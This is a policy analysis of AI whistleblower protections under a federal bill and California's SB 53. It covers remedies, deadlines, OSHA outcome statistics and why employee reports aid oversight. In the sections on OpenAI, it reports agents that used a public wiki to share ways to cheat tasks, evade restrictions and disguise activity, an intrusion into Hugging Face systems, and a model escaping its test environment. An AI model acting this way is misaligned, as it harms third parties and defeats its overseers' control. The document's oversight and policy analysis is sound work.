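Employees often rely on timing to prove that their report led to retaliation, but it is unclear how much weight timing would carry under the federal AI bill. The Whistleblower Protection Act expressly lets civil servants prove that their report was a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of it and acted soon afterwards. The Second Circuit treated that provision as a reason to read the Act more broadly than Sarbanes-Oxley. The AI bill borrows the aviation law's test, which has no such provision, so a company in New York could argue that knowledge and timing alone are not enough. Congress could add a similar provision to the bill.

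### The Labor Department and the courts

Under the federal bill, an employee would have to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor before suing. The Department of Labor would notify everyone named in the complaint. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the delay was not due to the employee's bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and have a jury trial.

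Within the Department of Labor, OSHA currently investigates retaliation complaints under 25 laws. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes the procedure. Investigators check that a complaint meets the legal minimum, ask the employer for its position and let the employee reply. They may interview witnesses, review documents and try mediation. Then they write up the evidence and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. Under the aviation law's rules, such a finding can lead to a preliminary order to reinstate the employee, which takes effect even if the employer asks for a hearing.

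An employee who reads only the bill could mithe deadline for filing a complaint, which is in the aviation law. She must file a complaint before she can sue, and that law gives her only 90 days. The bill requires the lawsuit itself to come within six years of the retaliation and within three years of the date when she knew, or should have known, the important facts. Someone who loses her job usually knows the facts at once, so she would normally have three years to sue. A researcher who spent four months looking for a lawyer before filing a complaint could therefore lose her federal claim more than two and a half years before the lawsuit deadline.

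The bill also bars any lawsuit filed more than 10 years after the retaliation. This limit has no effect if the six-year limit always applies. A lawyer might therefore argue that Congress meant to let employees use whichever of the two shorter deadlines comes later, but the wording gives that argument little support.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can sue in a California court without first complaining to an agency. The law's whistleblower section sets no filing deadline, so a court would probably apply California's general three-year limit for claims created by statute, although claims for penalties must often be filed within one year.

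SB 53 gives the employee a good chance of getting a court order early in the case. She may ask for a temporary order as soon as she sues, and the court must grant "appropriate" relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law's whistleblower protections. American courts usually require more, including evidence that the person asking will probably win. The judge must also consider whether leaving the company unchecked would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order.

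Such an order might keep a safety researcher in her job until trial, which matters if she is the person best placed to monitor the danger. However, the section does not mention reinstatement, and it allows the company to discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim. A company that accuses her of mishandling confidential files would rely on that exception.

### What a successful employee recovers

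The federal bill would entitle an employee who wins her case to her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. She would also recover her legal costs, including expert witness fees and reasonable lawyers' fees. The Labor Department or the court could order any other appropriate remedy.

An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and spends 18 months without work loses $450,000, which doubles to $900,000 before interest. But the bill doubles only the back pay "otherwise owed", and courts usually subtract what an employee earned elsewhere. If she found a job paying $200,000 a year after six months, her back pay would be $150,000 for the first six months plus $100,000 for the following year. That totals $250,000, or $500,000 when doubled. Skilled AI researchers can often find new work quickly, so doubling may be worth less to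 them than to workers in other industries.

Greenberg Traurig reads SB 53 as allowing covered employees to obtain damages for any harm they suffered, as well as court orders and lawyers' fees, though the law does not double any award. The relevant section mentions only the orders and fees, but it preserves every other remedy under state law. An employee could also claim that her dismissal violated public policy, and California courts can award punitive damages on such claims if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

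Recovering legal fees can matter more than the damages. Murray's legal bills were almost twice his award, so without fee recovery he would have lost about $870,000 even if his verdict had survived. The federal bill entitles a winning employee to legal fees, while SB 53 only authorises the court to award them.

| | Federal bill (not law) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days without a final decision | California court |
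| Time limit | 90 days to complain; then normally three years to sue, and never more than six on the plainest reading | None in the section; probably three years |
| Help before a final decision | Preliminary reinstatement under the aviation law's rules | Temporary order on reasonable cause |
| Lost pay | Double, with interest | Single, as damages |
| Lawyers' fees | Required | At the court's discretion |
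| Getting the job back | Required | Not mentioned, but a court might order it |

California's Labor Commissioner can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 on an employer for each violation of the state's whistleblower protections, according to LawAI, which calls the amount meagre. It is about 12 days' pay for the engineer who earns $300,000. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million does not cover retaliation. LawAI takes the $10,000 figure from section 1102.5, so a company might argue that the smaller penalty does not apply to retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken any other law.

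LawAI concedes that an employee's own lawsuit could deter a company more than the fine does. That seems right, but the damages alone would not trouble a large developer, since $900,000 is at most 0.18 percent of the annual revenue of a company that SB 53 classifies as large. The company may care more about having to hand over internal messages and explain them in open court. If a contract requires arbitration, much of that pressure disappears.

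### Lost equity

Frontier AI companies pay senior staff partly in shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk when he left OpenAI. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill mentions shares. Whether an employee could recover lost equity therefore depends on how she lost it.

An employee's claim to lost shares is strongest if she had already earned them and the company cancelled them because she reported a danger. The federal bill's compensatory damages should cover the loss, and a court could also order the company to return the shares, because the bill lets courts grant any other appropriate remedy. The bill also covers former workers, which would help if the company cancelled the shares after she left. In California, she would claim the value of the shares as damages. None of this would have helped Kokotajlo, because his equity was at stake over an agreement he had not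 signed, not over a report.

More often, an employee loses shares that she has not yet earned. Suppose the company had promised her $2 million in shares over four years, in equal monthly portions, and dismissed her on the first day of that period. After 18 months she would have missed $750,000 in shares. The federal bill doubles back pay but does not define it. If a court counts the shares as back pay, she would receive $1.5 million for them, rather than the $750,000 she would receive for an ordinary loss. That difference of $750,000 is nearly as much as the $900,000 she would receive for her salary.

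She could still earn the other $1.25 million if the court gave her the job back and the company restored the grant. If she did not return, the court would have to predict how long she would have stayed, and many people leave AI companies within four years. It would also have to value shares that may not trade on any exchange and whose price may have risen or fallen sharply since her dismissal. An employee with a good claim might recover all $2 million, but she couldn't count on it. A clause that named equity among the remedies and fixed a valuation date would remove much of this doubt.

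### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive and its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026 after a leave of absence. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s report that the product she had opposed would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. She called the company's allegation of sex discrimination "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

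Under the shifted burden, she would have to prove only that her objections contributed to her dismissal, not that they were the main reason or that the discrimination allegation was invented. Sayidali and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about causation when they write that almost no one could prove her dismissal was retaliation.

The short interval between her objections and her dismissal supports her claim, but other evidence would probably matter more. A court would want to know when the colleague complained, whether he did so on his own initiative, and whether the people who handled the complaint knew about her objections. If an executive annoyed by her objections urged the investigators to recommend dismissal instead of a warning, the objections would have contributed to her dismissal under any court's definition. If the company only asked its lawyers to review the dismissal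 more carefully because of her objections, the objections would have affected the process but would not have contributed to the dismissal under the Second Circuit's test.

OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the executive even if she had never objected to the product. A company can have this defence even when the allegation is false, provided it honestly believes the allegation and dismisses everyone it believes guilty of such conduct, but it has no defence even when the allegation is true if it usually gives other executives a warning. The best evidence would be how OpenAI had treated similar complaints about people who had not criticised a launch. Only OpenAI is likely to have those files, but a lawsuit would let her demand them.

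Her greater difficulty would be showing that she had made a protected disclosure. Sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Section 1102.5 would protect her objections only if she had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a breach of law, not just an unwise product. Her warnings about children might qualify if she had connected them to a specific legal duty. The federal bill, which Congress has not passed, would let her argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It is unconfirmed whether she has brought any claim.

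### How such claims fare

Employees rarely win a ruling from the Labor Department. In fiscal 2023, the latest year in OSHA's table of outcomes, the agency found for the employee in 23 of 3,649 cases, and another 868 ended in settlements. The Sarbanes-Oxley cases are the closest match for AI companies, since they mostly involve professional staff and use the same burden of proof as the federal bill. There are few each year, so the last column combines six years.

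| Outcome | All laws OSHA enforces, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 23 (0.6%) | 2 (1.8%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 868 (23.8%) | 17 (14.9%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 73 (64.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 10 (8.8%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Employee took the case to court | 42 (1.2%) | 12 (10.5%) | 89 (11.1%) |
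| Total | 3,649 | 114 | 803 |

About one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complaints over the six years ended in a settlement or a ruling for the employee. Some of the settlements may have been small; the table does not show the amounts, or what happened to the 89 cases that employees moved to federal court. Those cases may have included some of the strongest, because suing is expensive and lawyers prefer cases they expect to win.

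OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025 but opened only 3,352 for investigation, according to its fiscal 2027 budget request. Some of the others belonged with a different agency, and a new online form now redirects such complaints.

OSHA's open investigations were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, down from 187 the year before, after the agency assigned special teams to the oldest cases. That average understates how long the cases will take in the end, because they were still unfinished. OSHA's target for fiscal 2026 was an average of no more than 260 days. An AI employee under the federal bill could therefore often expect to reach the 180-day mark without a final decision and would have to choose between waiting and suing.

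OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey. The budget request proposed moving 38 of those posts to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over enforcement of every retaliation law except the one on workplace safety. AI complaints would presumably go there. Whether Congress has accepted the change is unconfirmed.

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 percent on appeal within the department. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law strictly and sometimes misapplied it, to employees' disadvantage. Courts have since clarified several points, but his findings show that some claims failed for reasons other than weak evidence of retaliation.

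Government auditors also found serious faults in the investigations. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* describes an audit covering the year to October 2009. About 80 percent of investigations missed at least one of eight essential steps, and OSHA found merit in only 2 percent of cases. A later audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) looked at OSHA's Region IX, which included California and had about twice the average caseload. Whistleblower Network News' *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* reports that 72 of the 75 sampled cases contained errors, often because investigators had not properly contacted the employee who complained. Sixty-six cases exceeded the legal time limit, by an average of 634 days.

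These audits are a reason not to assume that a dismissed complaint lacked merit, but they do not show that most dismissed complaints had merit, since an investigator can skip a step and still reach the right answer. Many complaints probably are weak, because filing is free and an employee who has just lost her job may sincerely misjudge the reason. Companies also have good reason to settle the strongest claims early, sometimes before anyone files a complaint, which leaves the agency with weaker ones.

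A low success rate could mean that few of the employees who complained had suffered retaliation, or that investigators missed many real cases. If employees win 5 of 100 complaints, investigators may have found the only 5 cases of retaliation, or they may have missed 45 of 50. To find out which, the department would have to give a random sample of dismissed complaints to new investigators, with enough time and full access to the employers' files, and count how many they decided differently.

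## Why employees' reports suit the oversight of AI risk

An employee who wins a retaliation case recovers her own losses, often years later. The larger reason to protect her is that other people may benefit from her report. That reason depends on four premises:

- AI companies hold important facts about risk that outsiders cannot see.
- Some of their employees see these facts and understand them.
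- Fear of retaliation keeps some of those employees silent.
- A report reaches someone who can use it.

Whistleblower protection helps expose a hidden danger only if all four conditions are true. A law against retaliation cannot reveal a fact that no employee has noticed, and it adds no information if the employee would have spoken anyway.

LawAI considers whistleblower laws a promising place for Congress to start because they could help with many different risks, burden companies little and are easy to enforce. This in effect treats the laws as a way for the government to gather information, like a power to demand documents or a duty to file reports. But an official has to suspect that a document exists before demanding it, and a reporting duty covers only the events its drafters thought of. An employee can volunteer a fact that nobody knew to ask about, although the government cannot make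 her do so.

### What OpenAI knew and when others found out

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, repeatedly acted on other organisations' websites without permission. The order of events shows that the company alone knew some of the facts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents begin using a German wiki as a message board | Outside researchers and Reuters, September 4 |
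| July 11–13 | Agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, July 16, without knowing whose agents they were |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own | OpenAI, July 21 |
| By September 7 | OpenAI sends the European Commission a report on the wiki | The Commission, September 7 |
| By October 6 | OpenAI knows of further incidents | OpenAI's chief executive, who promised to disclose them |

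Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's systems, but that nobody yet knew which model was responsible. Koch criticises OpenAI for disclosing its role only after that announcement. OpenAI's disclosure did come later, but its documents do not suggest that it was hiding what it knew. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' behaviour on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators connected this behaviour to the attack the next day, when they found that both companies were tracing the same stolen credentials.

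When OpenAI announced its role on July 21, it credited its security team with discovering the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This slightly overstates the team's part, because the alert concerned separate activity and Hugging Face's findings helped to establish the link. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described another incident on July 20, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. So the company did disclose some incidents unprompted.

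Whistleblowers can report only what someone has noticed. If OpenAI's account is accurate, nobody at the company knew of its role in the attack before July 20, so no employee could have revealed it, even though the evidence was in the company's records.

Employees of an AI company may know about an incident that outsiders have to piece together from indirect evidence. CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. The agents had exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. The messages were public, but outsiders had to use usernames, server logs and visits by OpenAI staff to infer whose agents had written them. Two people familiar with the matter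 told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks.

OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the story appeared. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, argues that the company knew before the Hugging Face attack, because computers at OpenAI had visited the wiki just before the agents' activity stopped. Reuters' sources imply a later date. Both accounts could be right if a few engineers saw the site early and either did not tell senior officials or did not understand what they had seen, but the visits alone cannot show whether this happened.

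Accounts also differ on whether anyone discouraged staff from looking further. Four people told Reuters that others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, makes the more serious allegation that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, which she attributes to the Reuters story rather than to her own reporting.

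According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. SB 53's duty to report deceptive models comes closest, but cheating on routine tasks probably does not raise catastrophic risk enough to trigger it. European law is less clear. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act sets a deadline of 15 days for reporting serious incidents and two days for the worst. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed do not cover this kind of event. The European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report.

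Koch cites press reports from late September of further cases, involving OpenAI's agents and an Australian Medicare site, and websites of US government agencies. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). His promise is the best evidence for the first premise, because it means the company knew of incidents that the public did not. Outsiders could not check his claim that these incidents were less severe, but some of his employees presumably could.

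### Who notices wrongdoing

The technical report describes how teams from across OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack, which means that many employees knew about the attack once the company had traced it. Gantt, a Harvard law student who supports the federal bill, argues more generally that employees have "unique visibility" into AI's risks. Employees also have to understand what they see, which is harder to establish than their access, and evidence from other industries helps more with that question.

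In the best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases revealed by the companies' own management, employees exposed about 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent), even though both had the job of looking for fraud. Still, others exposed most of the frauds, including journalists, financial analysts and industry regulators.

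Analysts and journalists can detect fraud partly because public companies must publish audited accounts. AI companies publish much less about their unreleased models, so employees may reveal a larger share of the problems that come to light there than they do in corporate fraud. But fewer problems may come to light overall, because fewer outsiders have anything to examine.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblower cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence (20 percent) and energy (17 percent). Just over half involved businesses, and most of the others involved governments. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes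 on each case, using interviews and press coverage to fill in 58 fields. They gave a range where they could not settle a point.

At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and about four in five of those employees were mid-level staff or executives. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. These figures fit the premise that insiders see and understand what goes wrong, but they partly reflect how the cases were selected, since people with vague or mistaken suspicions rarely become famous whistleblowers.

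Their motives were mixed. At least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons, at least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial motive. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the last figure is weak evidence of how well rewards would work. Dyck and his co-authors had better evidence, finding that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

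An engineer who resents her manager may be more willing to send officials a worrying test result, but her resentment does not make the result false, and officials can check it without deciding whether they trust her motives.

### Whether fear keeps employees silent

Whistleblowers have good reason to expect punishment. Between 57 and 67 percent of Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, including unjust dismissal in 20 to 30 percent of cases and death threats in at least 13 percent. Roughly half suffered damage to their careers. In the cases Dyck and his co-authors studied, 82 percent of the named employees said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly.

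Neither study shows that fear silences people, because everyone in both spoke up. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation weighed on at least 13 of their 30 whistleblowers, or 43 percent. To learn whether fear deters reporting, researchers would need the same figure for employees who saw a problem but kept quiet.

Beri and Baker's figure of 43 percent is consistent with fear making no difference to whether employees report, but also with fearful employees reporting much less often than others. Suppose that 30 employees reported, about 13 of whom were afraid, and another 70 stayed silent. If 30 of the silent employees were afraid, about 30 percent of both the fearful employees and the others reported. If 60 were afraid, only 18 percent of the fearful employees reported, compared with 63 percent of the others.

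Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They tried to reduce it by noting what held back colleagues who stayed silent, but those data were too sparse to publish. The sample leaves out reports that achieved nothing, and it cannot show how often whistleblowers are wrong. It also does not compare people with legal protection to people without it.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, uses increases in US states' unemployment benefits to test whether fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly but do not make workplaces more dangerous, so if fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet, they should complain more when benefits rise. The study found that workers did make more complaints to OSHA about workplace safety after benefits increased.

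This is the strongest evidence for the third premise, although it comes from ordinary workplaces. Unemployment benefits would not reassure an AI researcher much, because they replace only a small part of her pay and none of her equity. She can also find another job more easily than most workers, unless other companies avoid her, which Beri and Baker suggest is a serious risk in a small industry where people know each other. Social pressure discouraged at least 47 percent of the whistleblowers they studied, slightly more than fear of retaliation did, and a law against retaliation does not stop colleagues from excluding someone socially.

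There is little evidence from AI companies themselves. Gantt mentions an anonymous survey from 2024 in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. But a worried employee may have nothing specific to report, or may already be raising her concerns freely. A more useful survey would ask staff whether they had ever held back a safety concern, and why. It is unclear whether anyone has run one.

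The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the end of September have warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They know their former colleagues well, but they also have an interest in the dispute. Even if OpenAI dismissed them for a legitimate reason, colleagues who do not know that reason may become more cautious.

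Insiders spoke to Reuters about the wiki before those dismissals, so not everyone was too afraid to talk. But they spoke anonymously, and to a news organisation rather than a protected recipient. Officials cannot easily ask follow-up questions of an anonymous source in a news story, and OpenAI could have dismissed the sources for leaking if it had identified them.

### Whether a report reaches someone who can use it

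Distrust of how their reports would be handled discouraged at least 40 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, almost as many as fear of retaliation did. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went to someone outside. Many of them probably did so because their internal report had failed.

An accurate report can fail outside the organisation too. Harry Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in the sample, warned the SEC for years about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, but the agency did not uncover it. The SEC has since set up a whistleblower programme, which received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sift them. Each employee would therefore have to handle two or three tips every working day, which leaves little time for a complicated one. An office for frontier AI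 would receive far fewer reports because the industry employs far fewer people, though each report might take longer to assess.

The wiki incident shows how officials could have used an employee's report. According to Representative Pat Ryan, OpenAI refused after the Hugging Face attack to tell him and Representative Greg Casar whether it knew of similar cases. If an employee had told them about the wiki in August, they could have asked about it specifically, and a refusal would have been harder to defend. Outside evaluators were examining the Hugging Face attack that month. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI kept the wiki out of their review, while OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated. An official who knew about both incidents could have asked the evaluators for their own opinion.

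But California's law would probably not have protected that employee, even though her case best illustrates what employees know. Agents that exchange tips for cheating do not threaten 50 lives, so the law would have protected her only if her report revealed a legal violation.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They recommend paying informants a large share of any penalty, perhaps more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, and setting penalties high enough to make lawbreaking unprofitable. To protect informants, they recommend a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face violent threats, anonymous reporting and strong cybersecurity. They also want the office to be adequately staffed, well publicised and trusted, and to advise people who are unsure whether to report.

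These proposals are sensible, but the 30 cases support some better than others. Only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to their choice of famous cases. They recommend anonymous reporting because it should make retaliation harder, which is sound reasoning but does not come from their data. The advice service is more specific to AI, because an employee may find it hard to tell whether she has reasonable cause to believe that an unreleased system is dangerous.

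### Risks that are hard to regulate in advance

Safety rules usually specify what a company must do. A regulator can require a car to stop within a certain distance because engineers know how to measure braking and roughly what distance is safe. Nobody can yet write a comparable rule for an AI agent that works alone for days, because experts disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous tendency and what result should stop a release.

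A whistleblower law can work without legislators predicting how a model might cause harm or deciding which precautions are adequate, though they do have to describe the kind of harm that concerns them. If a new danger appears next year, an employee can report it under the same wording. Reporting duties are less flexible. OpenAI could treat the wiki incident as outside every existing standard because nobody had written one for agents that leave each other messages on public websites.

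This advantage depends on a broad definition of danger. SB 53 loses part of it by requiring listed behaviours and a minimum level of harm, while the federal bill's broader wording keeps more. But under the broader wording, an employee cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider substantial.

Employees' reports also help enforce transparency rules. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Suppose a company commits in its framework to monitoring every powerful agent during testing. Officials can read that commitment on the company's website, but they cannot see whether staff kept it in a given test. If someone switched the monitoring off to save time, the engineer who ran the test could report it.

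A penalty is more effective when violations are more likely to be detected. If a company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the state will discover a violation, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $20,000. At 30 percent, the expected cost is $300,000. A large developer may fear embarrassment more than the fine, but that also requires someone to discover the violation.

Beri and Baker call whistleblower programmes a "force multiplier" for this reason, and apply the idea beyond safety frameworks. Someone at a shipping firm could report that it was smuggling AI chips past American export controls. If countries agreed to limit AI development, a scientist could report that her government was cheating. A country that expects such reports has less to gain from breaking the agreement, and its rivals have less reason to break it first.

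LawAI adds that a new statute can encourage reports even from people an older law already protects. An employee may not know of section 1102.5, or may doubt that it applies to AI. A news story about a law written for her industry could persuade her to report a concern. This effect seems plausible, but nobody has measured it for SB 53.

### Recognising a danger

Most of the evidence about whistleblowers comes from fraud and other established kinds of wrongdoing. An accountant who finds invented sales knows that something is wrong, but a tester who finds that a model sometimes hides its mistakes knows only that it might do something worse. She may not be able to say how likely that is, and two competent experts might disagree widely about it.

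The pace of the work also differs. In four-fifths of Beri and Baker's cases the wrongdoing was continuous, and where the end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers reported within a year of discovering it, which usually left time to stop it. An AI company may train, test and release a model within a few months, so a tester who waits a year to be certain may report a danger from a model that is no longer in use.

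This objection counts more against some reports than others. Officials need facts that they cannot get elsewhere, such as what a test found, whether managers saw the result and whether the company's public statements match it. They do not need an employee's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which may be no better than anyone else's. In the wiki incident, for example, an employee could know, without making any forecast, that agents had posted thousands of messages on somebody else's website.

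Whistleblower laws are better suited to revealing events and test results than to settling how dangerous AI is. An employee who believes that a model is dangerous but has no new facts is unlikely to tell officials much that outside researchers have not. An office that receives reports can encourage useful ones by asking for evidence before opinions.

### Shared assumptions and honest disagreement

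People who choose to work on AI safety often share a view of the risks before they start. They may read the same books, have the same friends and use the same tests. Five reports from such people can look like independent confirmation even if all five depend on one flawed test. An office that judged the danger by the number of reports would then overestimate it.

If everyone on a safety team worries about biological weapons, the team may overlook a model that makes some users psychotic. Gantt gives roughly this example of a harm that SB 53 would miss. SB 53 makes the problem worse by protecting only covered employees, because product staff and contractors might notice different things. Wider coverage would bring in more people and more points of view.

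Officials can reduce the problem by tracing each report to its source. Two testers who ran separate experiments provide more evidence than ten colleagues who read about one experiment in the same internal message.

Employees may also agree about the facts but disagree about what to do. OpenAI published test results showing that its Astra model's written reasoning had become much less useful for revealing misbehaviour. Some of its researchers warned about this, according to Nolan, but the company released the model anyway. A critic inside OpenAI could have told officials that the release was reckless, and a colleague could have replied in good faith that the benefits justified it. The critic's report would have added mostly her judgment, since the company had already published the main result.

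Some of the October dispute was of this kind. ABC News reported that the dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. An official can check whether a company suppressed a test result, but has no comparable way to check whether its priorities were right.

A disagreement within a company can still be worth reporting if the company has hidden it. Suppose a developer announces that its safety team approved a release, when half the team objected in writing. Even if the objectors were wrong about the risk, the public was misled about what the experts thought. Officials who learn of the split can ask both sides for their reasons. The report is useful even if the officials end up agreeing with the company, as long as they treat it as a reason to investigate and not as a finding.

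### Fewer human witnesses

The case for relying on employees' reports depends on employees seeing the relevant information. They will see less of it if AI systems design the experiments, run them and summarise the results. An employee who reads only the summary cannot report what it leaves out.

In the Hugging Face attack, an early example, people at both OpenAI and Hugging Face learned much of what had happened from software. OpenAI's agents were active for days before anyone at the company noticed, and the first alert came from a monitoring tool. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

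If n people see a danger and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n.

| People who see the danger | Chance of a report if each has a 5% chance | Chance if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |

Somebody will probably speak if there are 50 witnesses, even if each of them is unlikely to, but probably nobody will if there are only three. Even a law that doubled each person's chance of speaking would leave a 73 percent chance that all three stay silent. Witnesses share managers and fears, so their decisions are not independent, and the real chance that someone in a large group speaks is probably lower than the table suggests. If only three people saw a test, the company can also easily guess who reported it, which gives each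 of them more reason to keep quiet.

AI agents have not so far replaced human witnesses. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, covers 1,206 agents connected with the attack, of which roughly 700 took part. METR found no evidence that any of the 1,206 had tried to warn a human, though the explainer gives three quotations in which an agent considered doing so. Developers might train future models to raise an alarm, but the alarm would normally go to the developer, and someone there would still have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

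Companies could preserve some human knowledge of what their agents do by keeping complete records and assigning people to read samples. Those readers would need protection more than most employees, because they might be the only people who knew of a danger, and the company would know who they were. SB 53 would probably cover them if the developer employed them directly, but not if they were contractors.

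## What the protections require of developers

Supporters argue that whistleblower laws require very little of AI companies. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the federal bill "imposes no affirmative obligations on affected companies". A company complies by not punishing people who lawfully report.

A ban on retaliation does not require developers to run tests, obtain licences or file anything, and it does not delay releases. It applies only once someone has reported and the company wants to treat her worse because of it. A duty to test models, by contrast, costs money every time a company trains one, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

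SB 53 forbids contracts that block protected reports, so developers have to review their contracts. Greenberg Traurig advises them to update their policies and employee contracts, check their agreements with contractors, and carefully review every adverse action against a covered employee. The law doesn't require that last review, but a cautious company will do it for every dismissal.

### The duties SB 53 adds

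The enacted text of SB 53, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires every frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights. The developer can keep a notice on display in each workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can write to each covered employee once a year and make sure they acknowledge the notice. The act requires "either" method, although Greenberg Traurig describes both as compulsory.

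Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response, so the channel has to carry messages both ways without revealing their identity.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. LawAI considers this the channel's most important feature because the board learns what worries employees and how managers have responded.

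The act specifies little else about how the channel should work, except that it must be "reasonable", a standard that LawAI criticises as too vague. A company could put in charge an executive who might be the subject of a report, or its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company and not to the employee. The act assumes that the company will investigate but does not specify how thoroughly, so a monthly message that the matter is still under review might technically comply.

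Some companies will do more than the act requires because their lawyers tell them to. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, lists employee training among the duties of large developers and recommends detailed logs of complaints and investigations. The act mentions neither. Both are sensible, since a company accused of retaliation will need records to defend itself, but the money spent on them is a precaution against lawsuits rather than a cost of complying with the act.

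Not all of this work is new. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that, according to the bill's sponsors, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes. Outsiders could not easily check how good these were. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* found that five of the six companies it looked at did not publish their policies. A company whose process lacked anonymity or monthly updates would have had to add them.

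### A rough estimate of the work

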